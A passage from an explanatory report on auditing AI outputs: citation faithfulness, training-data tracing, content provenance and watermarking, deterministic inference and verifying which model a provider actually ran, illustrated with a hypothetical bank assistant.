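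Part of the trouble is that information passes through many hands. One agent summarises a page, another turns the summaries into notes, and an *orchestrator* writes the report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, developed a way to find the agent that introduced an error. They compare each sentence an agent writes with the material that agent received:

1. A language model looks for passages in the agent's input that support the sentence. If the passages don't fully support it, the sentence is a *hallucination*.
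2. It then sets aside the passages that came without a citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the agent relied on uncited material.
3. Finally, it checks the citations on the sentence itself. The agent may have dropped all of them, or kept too few to cover what the sentence says.

Hirsch and colleagues applied this to three leading open-source systems on 20 research questions each. Agents that summarised one document at a time had the lowest error rates, from 0.9% to 14.9% of sampled sentences. Nvidia's AI-Q also has an agent that summarises all the documents from a search together, and it made mistakes in 62% of its sentences. Of the errors that reached AI-Q's final reports, 84.7% began with the orchestrator. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as a true sentence that had lost its source. These figures are approximate,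 since the automatic verdicts matched those of human annotators on only 76% of 50 sampled sentences.

Hirsch and colleagues raised citation recall by 5% with two small changes. They told the orchestrator to avoid uncited information and gave it snippets from the original pages instead of another agent's notes.

### A source that fits and a source that was used

A cited source can fully support a sentence even if the model never used that source. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation *correct* if the source supports the statement. (RAG is retrieval-augmented generation, which BankGPT does with its catalogue.) A citation is *faithful* if the source was retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it.

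A model asked for the capital of Germany can probably answer from its training. It may write "Berlin" and then cite a retrieved page that happens to give the same answer, which Wallat and colleagues call *post-rationalisation*. To the reader, the result looks exactly the same as if the model had taken the answer from the page.

Some systems are designed to add citations after the model has written its answer. For "post-hoc" citation in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (2025), the model is prompted to answer the question and then insert citations into the answer. These citations can help a reader check the answer, but they don't show how the model arrived at it.

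Other systems cite as they write, and it is harder to tell what their citations reflect. Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. They took a short cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", from one of the model's answers, added it to the end of a different document, and asked the question again. A model that cites what it has used should have no reason to switch to a document that merely contains a stray phrase. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was chosen at random, 57% when it was relevant but the model had previously ignored it, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

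The test had no control, as Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, point out. A model might have cited the altered document without the planted phrase, so they subtract that rate:

*effect of the phrase = P(cites document | phrase planted) − P(cites document | no phrase)*

The correction matters most for documents that the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer. Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, which still cited the altered document somewhere in its answer in 79% to 90% of cases. Without the planted phrase, the rate was 100%, because they had picked documents that the model cites. The 55% for Command R+ is therefore hard to interpret.

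For relevant documents that the model had ignored, the control rate is zero by construction, so the effect is real, but it was much smaller in Qwen than in Command R+. The citation moved to the altered document for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of statements on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web text. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and had cited the article on Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model then gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still among its documents.

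They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one was slightly worse on one set of questions. The experiment was large enough to detect an improvement of about seven percentage points. But it gave every agent the same five passages, so it doesn't show how the agents cite when they search for themselves.

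A citation that moves during the test doesn't prove that the original citation was false. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that once the words are in the plot summary, a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages. The test also shows only that the citation follows matching words, so the model could still have taken Ledger's name from the Ledger article. A citation that doesn't move has passed only one test and could still be false.

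For this reason, van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside the model Llama-3.1-8B. They ran each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with an irrelevant one. Then they copied some of the model's internal values from one run into the other and measured how much this changed its tendency to start a citation. This technique, *activation patching*, shows which parts of the model affect whether it cites.

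Much of the decision to cite depended on a name appearing in both the question and the document. At an early stage, the model in effect marks "Uganda" in the question as a word that also occurs in the document. Copying the internal values at that one word from one run to the other was enough to switch the citation on or off, even though both runs used the same question. Van Dort and Heuss also found that they could increase or decrease citing almost independently of answering. When they amplified the parts involved by 20%, the model supplied more than 90% of its missing citations, and its answers hardly changed. This evidence is more direct than that from the planting tests, but it comes from simple one-fact questions and a small model. None of these percentages is an estimate for the best models of late 2026.

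This is a particular concern for BankGPT because the bank fine-tuned it on its own transcripts and mortgage policies. A general model is unlikely to know the income limit for product 507 from memory, but BankGPT may give the limit it learned from an old transcript while citing the current catalogue entry. As long as the two agree, the answer is right and the citation supports it. When the bank changes the limit, BankGPT may keep giving the old one, and earlier citation checks would not have revealed this risk.

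The bank can test for this. Wallat and colleagues note that if someone alters the relevant information in a faithfully cited document, the model should change its statement or rely on different evidence. An engineer could change 2,300 to 2,900 in a copy of the catalogue and ask the question again. If the assistant still writes 2,300 and cites the altered entry, the figure came from somewhere else.

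### Kosmos, a system with a link for every statement

Kosmos is an "AI scientist" that the company Edison Scientific introduced in November 2025. Traceability was one of its design goals. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe how it works in *Kosmos*. A scientist supplies a dataset and a research objective. Kosmos then runs agents in cycles for up to 12 hours, some to analyse the data and others to search the literature. An average run involves about 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. After each cycle, Kosmos adds summaries of the agents' results to a shared store, which the developers call a world model, and uses it to plan the next cycle.

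At the end, the system writes three or four reports. Every statement in them cites either a paper that a literature agent found or a *notebook* that a data agent created. A notebook is a document that contains code and its results. A reader who doubts a number can rerun the calculation, which makes a notebook a stronger citation than a link to a web page.

To measure accuracy, Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports and sorted them by origin. They asked expert scientists to check each statement through their own analysis or literature search and mark it as supported or refuted. Mitchener and colleagues reported the percentages below, and the counts are the only whole numbers that match those percentages and add up to 102.

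| Type of statement | Accurate | Count |
|---|---|---|
| From data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| From the literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis of the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

The experts did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. This made their verdicts more independent, but it also meant that they tested the statements and not the links. A true statement whose link led to the wrong notebook would still appear as accurate in the table.

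Synthesis statements did worst, as one might expect, since they interpret sources and no single source contains them. In one run, on the brain chemistry of cooled mice, Kosmos looked for a correlation that would suggest the brain was making new nucleotides (the building blocks of DNA). It found no strong correlation and concluded that the brain was recycling old nucleotides. Mitchener and colleagues consider the case against new production unproven, because the data recorded the levels of each substance at one moment, not the rates at which the brain made them. A reader who followed the link would have found a sound calculation, but the mistake was in the step from the calculation to the conclusion, which no link covers.

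The sample had only 19 synthesis statements, so the true accuracy of such statements could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The developers also chose the three reports themselves, as representative ones. Even so, the ranking suggests that a reader with limited time should check synthesis statements first. In the mortgage case, that means starting with "this product suits you" rather than "the minimum income is 2,300", which has a source the reader can open.

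### Back to the training data

If a model answers from memory, the source is somewhere in its training data. The weights contain no references to that data, and *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the major developers keep the origins of their training data secret. Tracing is therefore easiest for fully open models such as the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo, whose training data is all public.

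Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, present a tool that searches this data for passages matching the model's answer word for word. For the largest OLMo model it covers 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, and a search takes about 4.5 seconds. It works as follows:

1. The tool finds every stretch of the answer that occurs verbatim in the training data and that it cannot extend any further.
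2. It keeps the most distinctive stretches. To do this, it multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and picks the lowest results, which favours long stretches with rare words. An answer of 450 tokens keeps 23.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches and combines passages from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how well they match the whole conversation.

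The tool is fast because its developers index every position in the training data in advance. The index is sorted alphabetically by the text that starts at each position. To look up a phrase, the tool finds where the phrase would belong in the index, as a reader does in a dictionary. The longest match must be at one of the two entries next to that place, so a single search is enough.

The tool can show, for example, that a line in an OLMo story also occurs in a piece of fan fiction about hobbits, but not that the model learned the line there. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents it finds as causes of the answer, or even as evidence for it. A common phrase may occur in thousands of documents, and the model might have written it even if any one of them had been missing from its training data. The text that most influenced the answer may also use different words.

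Computer code illustrates that second problem, because a programmer can rename every variable without changing what the program does. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which seldom contain a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it ranked the true source first less often than a rival method did, by 30 to 45 percentage points, because each new name splits the match into short fragments that many documents share.

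The matches may also be in the wrong part of the answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on a model's moral judgements and found that 86% of the matching text was in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision. Decisions are probably much shorter than reasoning, which would explain some of the gap. Still, an investigator who traced BankGPT's answer this way might find the source of a stock phrase about fixed rates but learn nothing about why BankGPT recommended product 507.

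*Influence estimation* asks about causes directly. If *f* is the probability that the model gives a certain answer, the influence of a training document *d* is

*influence(d) = f(trained on everything) − f(trained on everything except d)*

If the assistant recommends product 507 with a probability of 67%, but only 64% after the bank retrains it without a certain transcript, the transcript's influence is three percentage points. Retraining a large model once for every document is infeasible, so researchers estimate each document's influence from *gradients*, which describe how training on the document changes the model's weights and how that change affects the answer. According to Liu and colleagues, even these estimates take too much computation for training data with trillions of tokens.

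These methods are more practical for small datasets. In a test described in *TRAK* (2023), researchers fine-tune a model on a set of abstracts and keep only the questions it answers correctly afterwards but not before. The method then has to identify the abstracts that taught the model the answers. The bank can similarly compare BankGPT with the model it bought. If only the fine-tuned version favours product 507, the bank can remove the suspect transcripts and train again.

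Measuring influence can also miss sources that contain the same information. If a hundred transcripts contain the same outdated income limit, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each has an influence near zero. To see their combined effect, the bank would have to remove them as a group, so it would first have to suspect them.

### Marks on the finished file

The methods so far need access to the system or its data. Another approach puts a mark on the output itself, so someone who receives a file can find out where it came from.

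C2PA is an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group. A program or camera that supports it attaches a *manifest* to each file it creates, with statements such as which program made the file, whether it used AI, and which earlier files went into it. The program computes a hash of the file's content, excluding the space that holds the manifest, and a hash of each statement. It lists these hashes in a summary and adds a *digital signature*, a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key. A certificate links the public key to a name, such as the bank's.

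If someone changes one digit in a signed PDF, or a website compresses a signed photograph, the file's hash no longer matches. This happens even if the change to the photograph is invisible, because the hash is computed from the file's bytes. A program that supports C2PA can sign a new manifest that lists the old file as an ingredient, much like a "derived from" arrow in PROV. Many programs drop the manifest instead, and a screenshot never includes it. A checker can't distinguish the resulting file from one that never had a manifest, so a missing manifest isn't evidence of anything about a file's origin or history.

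A *watermark* is part of the content itself. In an image, it is a pattern of changes too small to see, and it can survive compression that would break a hash. In text, it is a pattern in the choice of words. One common design uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide all possible next tokens into a "green" half and a "red" half, and then raises the scores of the green ones a little. Ordinary text has about 50% green tokens and marked text has more. Someone with the key counts the green tokens *g* among a total of *n* and computes

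*z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4)*

For 140 green tokens out of 200, *z* is about 5.7, and unmarked text would reach that count by chance about once in 130 million times. If the customer then rewrites the answer so that only half the tokens keep their pattern, the expected count falls to 120. Unmarked text would reach that count by chance about once in 350 times, which is too often to justify accusing anyone of using AI.

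Watermarks of this kind work poorly where the wording is fixed. If the only correct next token is "4.6", a small bonus for other tokens will not change it, and should not. Where several tokens are plausible, the bonus can change the content as well as the style. In the earlier example of token scores, "tracker" had a probability of 24% at temperature 1. If only "tracker" is green and the bonus adds 1.5 to its score, its probability rises to 59%, so the watermark could change which mortgage the model recommends. Other designs avoid this by hiding the pattern in the random draws, so that each token keeps its original probability on average.

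Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect that it is artificial. The marking must be effective and robust as far as technically feasible. The Act's preamble mentions watermarks, metadata and cryptographic proofs of origin as possible methods. Tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt. Unlike the logging rules, the duty isn't limited to high-risk systems, so it would probably cover BankGPT. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but the amendments of July 2026 gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply.

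A mark that satisfies this duty tells the customer that a machine wrote the recommendation. The customer already knew that.

A signed manifest can contain more information, but it can be valid even when the file's content is false. Suppose the bank signs a PDF of the recommendation. The hash matches, the signature is the bank's, and the manifest correctly names BankGPT as the program that wrote the text. But the PDF gives the wrong minimum income, 2,300, because the assistant copied the figure from version 12 of the catalogue entry. Similarly, someone can display a fake picture on a good screen and photograph it with a camera that supports C2PA. The camera will correctly sign the photograph as genuine, even though the picture it shows is fake.

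The bank could list version 12 of the catalogue entry, with its hash, as an ingredient of the signed PDF. The customer's adviser could then ask for that version, use the hash to check that the bank hadn't altered it since, and compare its income limit with the lending policy.

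## Running the same generation twice

Suppose the bank has kept everything it needs to repeat the conversation: the weights, the template, the catalogue entry, the customer's message, the temperature and the seed. An investigator runs BankGPT again and compares the new answer with the old one. Whether the two answers count as the same depends on what the investigator wants to find out.

### Four senses of "the same"

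| What is the same | Test | An auditor needs it to |
|---|---|---|
| Bits | Every score matches, down to the last binary digit | Blame a changed answer on the one input that the auditor changed |
| Text | Every token matches | Confirm that this configuration writes the answer the customer received |
| Distribution | Over many runs, each answer comes up equally often | Estimate how many other customers got the same advice |
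| Conclusion | Both answers recommend the same product | Decide whether the bad advice depended on an accident of wording |

*Deterministic inference* means running a model so that the same input and settings always give identical bits. If the random draws are also the same, identical bits guarantee identical text, and therefore the same conclusion. However, two runs can reach the same conclusion through different text, or produce the same text from different bits.

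Replaying one run does not show how likely its output was. In the earlier example, "tracker" had a probability of 24%. If the customer read about a tracker mortgage, an exact replay will produce "tracker" every time and make it look inevitable. To estimate the probability, the investigator has to run the model with many different seeds. A hundred runs would estimate it to within about eight percentage points, and a thousand to within about three.

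*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) lists safety audits among the tasks that need bit-for-bit identical outputs. An audit that reconstructs one incident does need them, but an audit of how often a model gives dangerous advice needs the distribution of the model's outputs.

The strictest standard comes from software engineering. A *reproducible build* lets anyone who starts from the declared source code and tools obtain exactly the same program, bit for bit, so a hacked build server can't insert code unnoticed. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, wants to extend this standard to AI, arguing that nobody can audit a trillion-parameter model by reading it, but people can check that the claimed inputs produce the claimed outputs. Hatta is mainly concerned with training, which is enormously expensive to repeat, while a single answer can be repeated in seconds.

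### Why temperature zero is not enough

Temperature 0 removes chance from the choice of token, but the scores themselves can still vary from run to run, because computers round.

A computer stores most numbers with a fixed count of significant digits. With three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 comes out as 1,250. Real formats round in the same way after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote with the AI company in September 2025, gives an extreme example:

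*(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0*

*0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1*

In the upper line, the 0.1 disappears when the computer adds it to a much larger number. In another example from the article, adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders gives 102 different totals.

A language model's scores come from a great many long sums, and the order of addition depends on how busy the server is. To use its hardware efficiently, a server processes several customers' requests together in a *batch*. When the batch is large, each core of the graphics processor (GPU) can add up one request's numbers from start to finish. When the batch is small, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then combines the partial sums. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CORUN*, illustrate this with a sum of four numbers. Take 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, and keep three digits:

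- In a large batch, one core adds from left to right. 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and so do the next two additions. The total is 100.
- In a small batch, one core adds 100 + 0.4 and gets 100, while another adds 0.4 + 0.4 and gets 0.8. Together they make 100.8, which rounds to 101.

Other customers' requests affect only the order in which the numbers are added, and their data never enters the sum. But the customer cannot control how many other people are using the assistant at that moment.

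Thinking Machines Lab found that the unpredictable order in which GPU cores finish does not make a language model's output vary in normal operation, although engineers often blame it. Repeating one large multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical bits every time, and a server that received exactly the same set of requests would give the same answers.

Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), however, found in *BlockLock* that one Nvidia software library gave varying answers on the H100 GPU even when a prompt ran alone at temperature 0. At the 280th step, a token's score changed from 24.625 to 24.5, and another token then scored higher. In the 16-bit format common for such models, neighbouring numbers of that size are 0.125 apart, so this was the smallest possible change.

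Thinking Machines Lab tested how much the batch matters in practice by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". This difference in wording doesn't change the conclusion, but each new token depends on the ones before it, so a small difference can grow into a different answer.

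Two runs can also produce identical text with different scores. When Qi and colleagues reran requests in ordinary batches, varying the other requests in the batch, the text was the same in 52.59% of pairs, but the scores of the 20 leading tokens matched throughout in only 35.93%. About one pair in six therefore had identical text but different scores.

BankGPT may well run at a temperature above 0. The seed then fixes the random draws, but rounding differences between runs slightly change the tokens' probabilities, so a draw close to the boundary between two tokens' ranges can select a different token.

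### Keeping the order fixed

A *kernel* is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices. Thinking Machines Lab wrote *batch-invariant* kernels, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. One of them handles attention, the operation in which the model draws on earlier tokens. Ordinary software might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250 under one load and a different number of pieces under another. The batch-invariant kernel always divides them into three pieces of 256 tokens and one of 232. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

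In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved attention kernel. The improved version took 62% longer than the ordinary software. Equivalently, its throughput (work done per second) was 38% lower, since 26/42 is about 0.62. Published figures for later systems use both measures.

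Batch-invariant kernels slow down every request in the batch, even if only one of them needs an exact replay. LLM-42 lets the server write quickly and checks the result afterwards. Suppose it has already confirmed the token "a":

1. The server writes three more tokens in the ordinary way: "five-year", "tracker", "mortgage".
2. The model reads all four tokens together in a batch whose shape never changes, and works out which token should follow each one.
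3. If it agrees with all three new tokens, the server releases them, along with one more that the check has produced.
4. If the check gives "fixed" instead of "tracker", the server keeps "five-year", puts "fixed" after it, discards "mortgage" and continues from there.

In practice, the server checks 32 to 64 tokens at a time. It also replaces the intermediate values it stored during the fast run, because rounding differences in them could affect later tokens. In one of Gond and colleagues' tests, more than half of the requests never needed a correction.

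The Chinese developer DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels into the software for its V4 models. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, describe two attention kernels that DeepSeek uses to generate tokens. One gives each request to a single core. The other spreads a request over several cores when some would otherwise be idle, but adds the numbers in the same order as the first.

CoRun keeps the ordinary kernels and processes each prompt separately. It then generates tokens in a fixed-size batch, with 256 slots in the tests, and fills empty slots with dummy requests. BlockLock also fixes the batch size, but pads each prompt to a standard length so that the server can process several prompts together. It has a separate mode for auditing a single request.

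The table gives the cost of each method. vLLM and SGLang are two open-source programs for running language models, and Vosti is a system that Qin and colleagues built.

| Method | Measured cost | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab's kernels | 62% more running time | Ordinary vLLM |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | 24% to 36% lower throughput | Ordinary SGLang |
| LLM-42 | 2% lower throughput when one request in 11 needs protection | Ordinary SGLang |
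| DeepSeek-V4's kernels | Negligible, according to DeepSeek | Ordinary kernels |
| CoRun | 68% more time per decoding step, with 32 requests | Ordinary vLLM |
| BlockLock | 5.4% to 6.9% more running time | Ordinary vLLM |
| Vosti | 1.36 to 3.19 times the throughput when writing tokens, though still slower than ordinary vLLM | vLLM's deterministic mode |

These figures come from different models, hardware and workloads, so they can't be used to rank the methods. BlockLock's overhead, for example, rose to 43.5% on code-editing requests of very different lengths, where much of the work went into padding. CoRun suits a busy server, but it was slower than batch-invariant kernels when there was only one active request and more than 64 places to fill.

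LLM-42's 2% is also a poor guide for a bank, which would have to generate every answer deterministically from the start. The bank can't know in March which customer will complain, and a deterministic rerun in June may not match an answer that the server wrote in March with ordinary batching. The evidence on LLM-42's speed when all answers are deterministic is mixed. Gond and colleagues found it faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on all but one of eight workloads. Zhao and colleagues, who built the rival CoRun, found it slower than batch-invariant kernels. In their tests, LLM-42 discarded about 18% of the tokens from an eight-billion-parameter model and 45% of those from a model that sends each token through only some of its parts. In the second model, a tiny difference may change which parts a token goes through.

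### What "deterministic" covers

Besides varying its batches, a server may read a long prompt in pieces or reuse work from an earlier request that began with the same text. Qin and colleagues therefore define determinism for the whole system. With the model, software and hardware fixed, any two requests with the same prompt and initial sampling state must get bit-identical scores and the same tokens at every position that both runs reach. If one run stops after 50 tokens and another after 80, the first 50 must match exactly.

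They tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang against this definition, each with two attention kernels, FA3 and Triton. The table shows how many comparisons gave identical scores on Gemma3-4B, a small Google model.

| System | Different batch | Prompt read in pieces | Answer read back instead of written | Earlier work reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, FA3 | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
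| vLLM, Triton | 242 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 192 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| SGLang, FA3 | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
| SGLang, Triton | 256 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 9 of 14 |
| Vosti | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |

On another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four existing setups matched every time. A mode can be deterministic for one model and not for another, so a bank should test the mode on its own model. Qin and colleagues say the mismatches needn't be bugs, since each mode was built for a narrower purpose.

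The column on reading an answer back matters for audits because an auditor could check a supplier's output by having a model read the finished answer in one pass, which is much faster than writing it again token by token. With most of these setups, however, an honest answer would almost never match bit for bit.

Vosti gets its results by fixing the choice of kernels in advance. Its developers also wrote a machine-checked proof that scheduling and reusing work can't change a request's scores. The proof assumes that the compiler and the GPU work correctly, and the system runs on only one GPU at a time.

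Image generators have the same problem, and it is easier to see. In *Reproducible by Seed?* (November 2026), Conde, Qi and colleagues tested six models with the prompt and seed fixed. Repeating a run under the same conditions always gave exactly the same image, but generating the image in a batch instead of alone changed nearly every image. The exception was HiDream-O1, whose images changed in only one of the three number formats tested. Most of the altered images were just as good, but Qwen-Image drew a scoreboard correctly when run alone and with wrong or corrupted digits when run in a batch. Conde and colleagues know of no one who has tested methods like those above on image generators.

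### Retired models, changed pages and live tools

These guarantees apply to one configuration. If a supplier retires the version that answered the customer, nobody without the weights can replay the answer, and running its successor only shows what the successor does. A bank that holds its own weights can archive them cheaply, since an eight-billion-parameter model in a 16-bit format takes up 16 gigabytes. The bank would also have to keep the serving software and a working GPU of the same type. When Conde and colleagues moved one image model between two types of Nvidia GPU, none of its 100 images came out identical. On newer hardware, an investigator may have to settle for reproducing the distribution of outputs or the conclusion, which is probably enough for most complaints about bad advice.

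Even a perfectly repeatable model receives a different input if the web page it reads has changed. If the bank has corrected the catalogue's income limit since March, a rerun against the live page might give sound advice and appear to clear the assistant. The investigator therefore has to use the saved March version. A rerun against the live page can still help establish whether customers remain at risk.

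Live tools make replay even harder. An agent that called an affordability calculator in March may get a different result in June, and if it also submitted an application, repeating that call would submit a second one. The safe method is to return the recorded results instead of calling the tools. This works as long as the agent makes the same calls in the same order. The record has no result for a new call.

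Ordinary batching is enough to cause that. Qi and colleagues tested 188 requests that required a model to call a function and found that two, or about 1%, produced a different call when the batch changed. If the same rate applied independently to each of an agent's 20 calls, about 19% of replays would differ from the record somewhere. Deterministic inference prevents this when the replay's inputs are unchanged. If the investigator changes an input, the agent may legitimately make new calls, so the bank also needs test copies of its tools that don't affect real accounts.

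### Changing one input

Reproducing an error doesn't explain it. Qin and colleagues point out that a system could give every token a score of zero, always output the same token, and be perfectly deterministic. Rerunning a generation becomes informative when the investigator changes something.

In the mortgage case, the investigator would first replay the conversation unchanged and check that the answer matches. They would then move product 507 from the top of the template's list to the bottom, changing nothing else. Suppose BankGPT now recommends product 512. Suppose also that when the investigator restores the list and lowers the customer's income from 2,600 to 1,600, it recommends product 507 again. The order of the list affected the recommendation and a large drop in income did not, even though the assistant had written that the income "comfortably covers" the repayments.

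This reasoning depends on holding everything else fixed. Conde and colleagues make the same point about tests on generated images, which assume that any difference comes from the change under test and not from how the server ran. Without exact replay, the investigator could run each version many times and compare the results. An 80% chance of detecting that a change had reduced "tracker" from 24% to 14% would require about 240 runs of each version.

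An investigator who can see the scores needs only one run to read the next-token probabilities. Rounding differences are far too small to hide a fall in probability from 24% to 14%. Exact replay matters most for long answers and chains of tool calls, where one early token can change everything after it.

Any change to the input shifts the scores a little, so even an irrelevant change could reverse the ranking of two nearly tied products. The investigator should therefore try several orders of the list, and some harmless edits, before concluding that the order caused the result. One cause can also hide another, as with duplicate training transcripts. If the template lists product 507 first and also labels it popular, the investigator may have to remove both to see any change.

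## Proving which model produced an output

Rerunning the mortgage conversation helps only if the investigator uses the same model that answered the customer. If a supplier hosts that model, the bank has to trust what the supplier says about the weights, their precision and the settings. *Inference verification* means checking that an output came from the declared model and settings. In this field, the *provider* is the party that runs the model, whatever its role under the AI Act, and the *verifier* is the party that checks.

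A provider can cut costs in ways the customer won't notice. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists switching to smaller models at busy times, using lower-precision number formats, skipping layers, shortening the context, reducing reasoning and reusing cached answers to similar questions.

Honest mistakes can do as much damage as deliberate deception. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes two incidents from 2025. Many companies sell access to Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. When Moonshot compared their services with a reference version, some reached only 61% to 72% similarity on rough statistics about how the model called tools. At Anthropic, a bug in the serving software blocked the most likely tokens, and nobody found it for weeks. The model put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions and made obvious syntax errors in code.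 Checking the weights alone would have missed the bug, because the fault was in how the software picked tokens.

### Repeating the draw

A verifier with a copy of the model could rerun the request and compare the texts, but rounding can make two correct runs diverge. Token-DiFR, the main method Karvonen and colleagues propose, measures the size of each disagreement.

It relies on *Gumbel-Max sampling*, a common way to draw tokens. The software adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total:

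*total for token i = zᵢ + T · gᵢ*

Here *zᵢ* is the score, *T* is the temperature and *gᵢ* is the random number, or noise. The noise comes from a distribution (the Gumbel distribution) that makes each token win exactly as often as its probability requires. The check has five steps:

1. The provider and the verifier agree on a seed, and the provider generates the answer in the ordinary way.
2. The verifier feeds the question and the finished answer to its own copy of the model. One pass gives the scores at every position, and reading often runs three to five times as fast as writing.
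3. The verifier recreates the noise from the seed and adds it to the scores.
4. At each position, it subtracts the claimed token's total from the highest total. The result is zero if the claimed token is the winner.
5. It caps extreme values, averages the results over many tokens and compares the average with those of runs known to be honest.

Suppose the temperature is 1 and the two candidate tokens are "fixed", with a score of 2.0, and "tracker", with a score of 1.4. The seed adds noise of 0.1 to "fixed" and 0.9 to "tracker". The totals are then 2.1 and 2.3, so "tracker" wins despite its lower score. The result is 0 if the provider returned "tracker" and 0.2 if it returned "fixed".

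Rounding alone seldom produces a gap that large. In honest runs of Llama-3.1-8B, only about one token in a thousand scored above 0.12. When Karvonen and colleagues compressed the weights from 16 bits each to 4, a common way to save memory, at least one token in a hundred scored above 1.04.

A single token is weak evidence of which model produced an output. More than 98% of tokens usually match exactly when the provider is honest, but about 92% or 93% match when the provider has compressed the weights to 4 bits. In 300 tokens, one would expect about six mismatches or fewer from the honest provider and more than 20 from the one using compressed weights.

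The table shows how well Token-DiFR detected four changes to Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested. Each figure is an AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen batch of tokens from the altered system scores higher than a randomly chosen batch from the unaltered one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

| Change | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
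|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.978 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit storage of the values kept from earlier tokens | 0.832 | 0.922 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

The result in the last row is weak because the honest runs came from two types of GPU. On this model, changing the hardware causes differences large enough to hide a small change in temperature. When the provider and the verifier used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even that change. For the two smaller models, detection was almost as accurate when the hardware differed.

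An answer of 200 tokens is too short for the subtler checks. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that with batches of thousands of tokens, the method verifies the batch as a whole and not each answer in it. The bank could learn that its supplier provided the declared service during March, but not that this customer's answer was produced as declared.

The shared seed also lets a verifier catch a provider that disguises a compressed model by lowering the temperature. Without the seed, a verifier can check only whether the tokens are about as probable, on average, as the real model's tokens should be, and the provider can lower the temperature until that average looks right. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this, a check based on averages did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still detected the compression.

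Sampling at temperature 0 adds no noise, so nobody has to share a seed. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five companies that sell access to Llama 3.1 8B. The results for Groq and Silicon Flow were consistent with the number formats they advertised. The other three differed more from the reference, but two of them used an older conversation template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. A service with a high score differs from the reference but isn't necessarily worse. A provider could also pass spot checks like these by running the full model only at temperature 0.

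The larger obstacle for the bank is that the verifier needs the model's weights. A supplier that keeps the weights secret can use Token-DiFR to look for bugs on its own servers, but the bank can't use it to check the supplier.

### Fingerprints of internal values

If the provider and the verifier get the same token, that is weak evidence about how the provider computed it. The model's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes before scoring possible next tokens, are stronger evidence because even a small change to the weights alters them.

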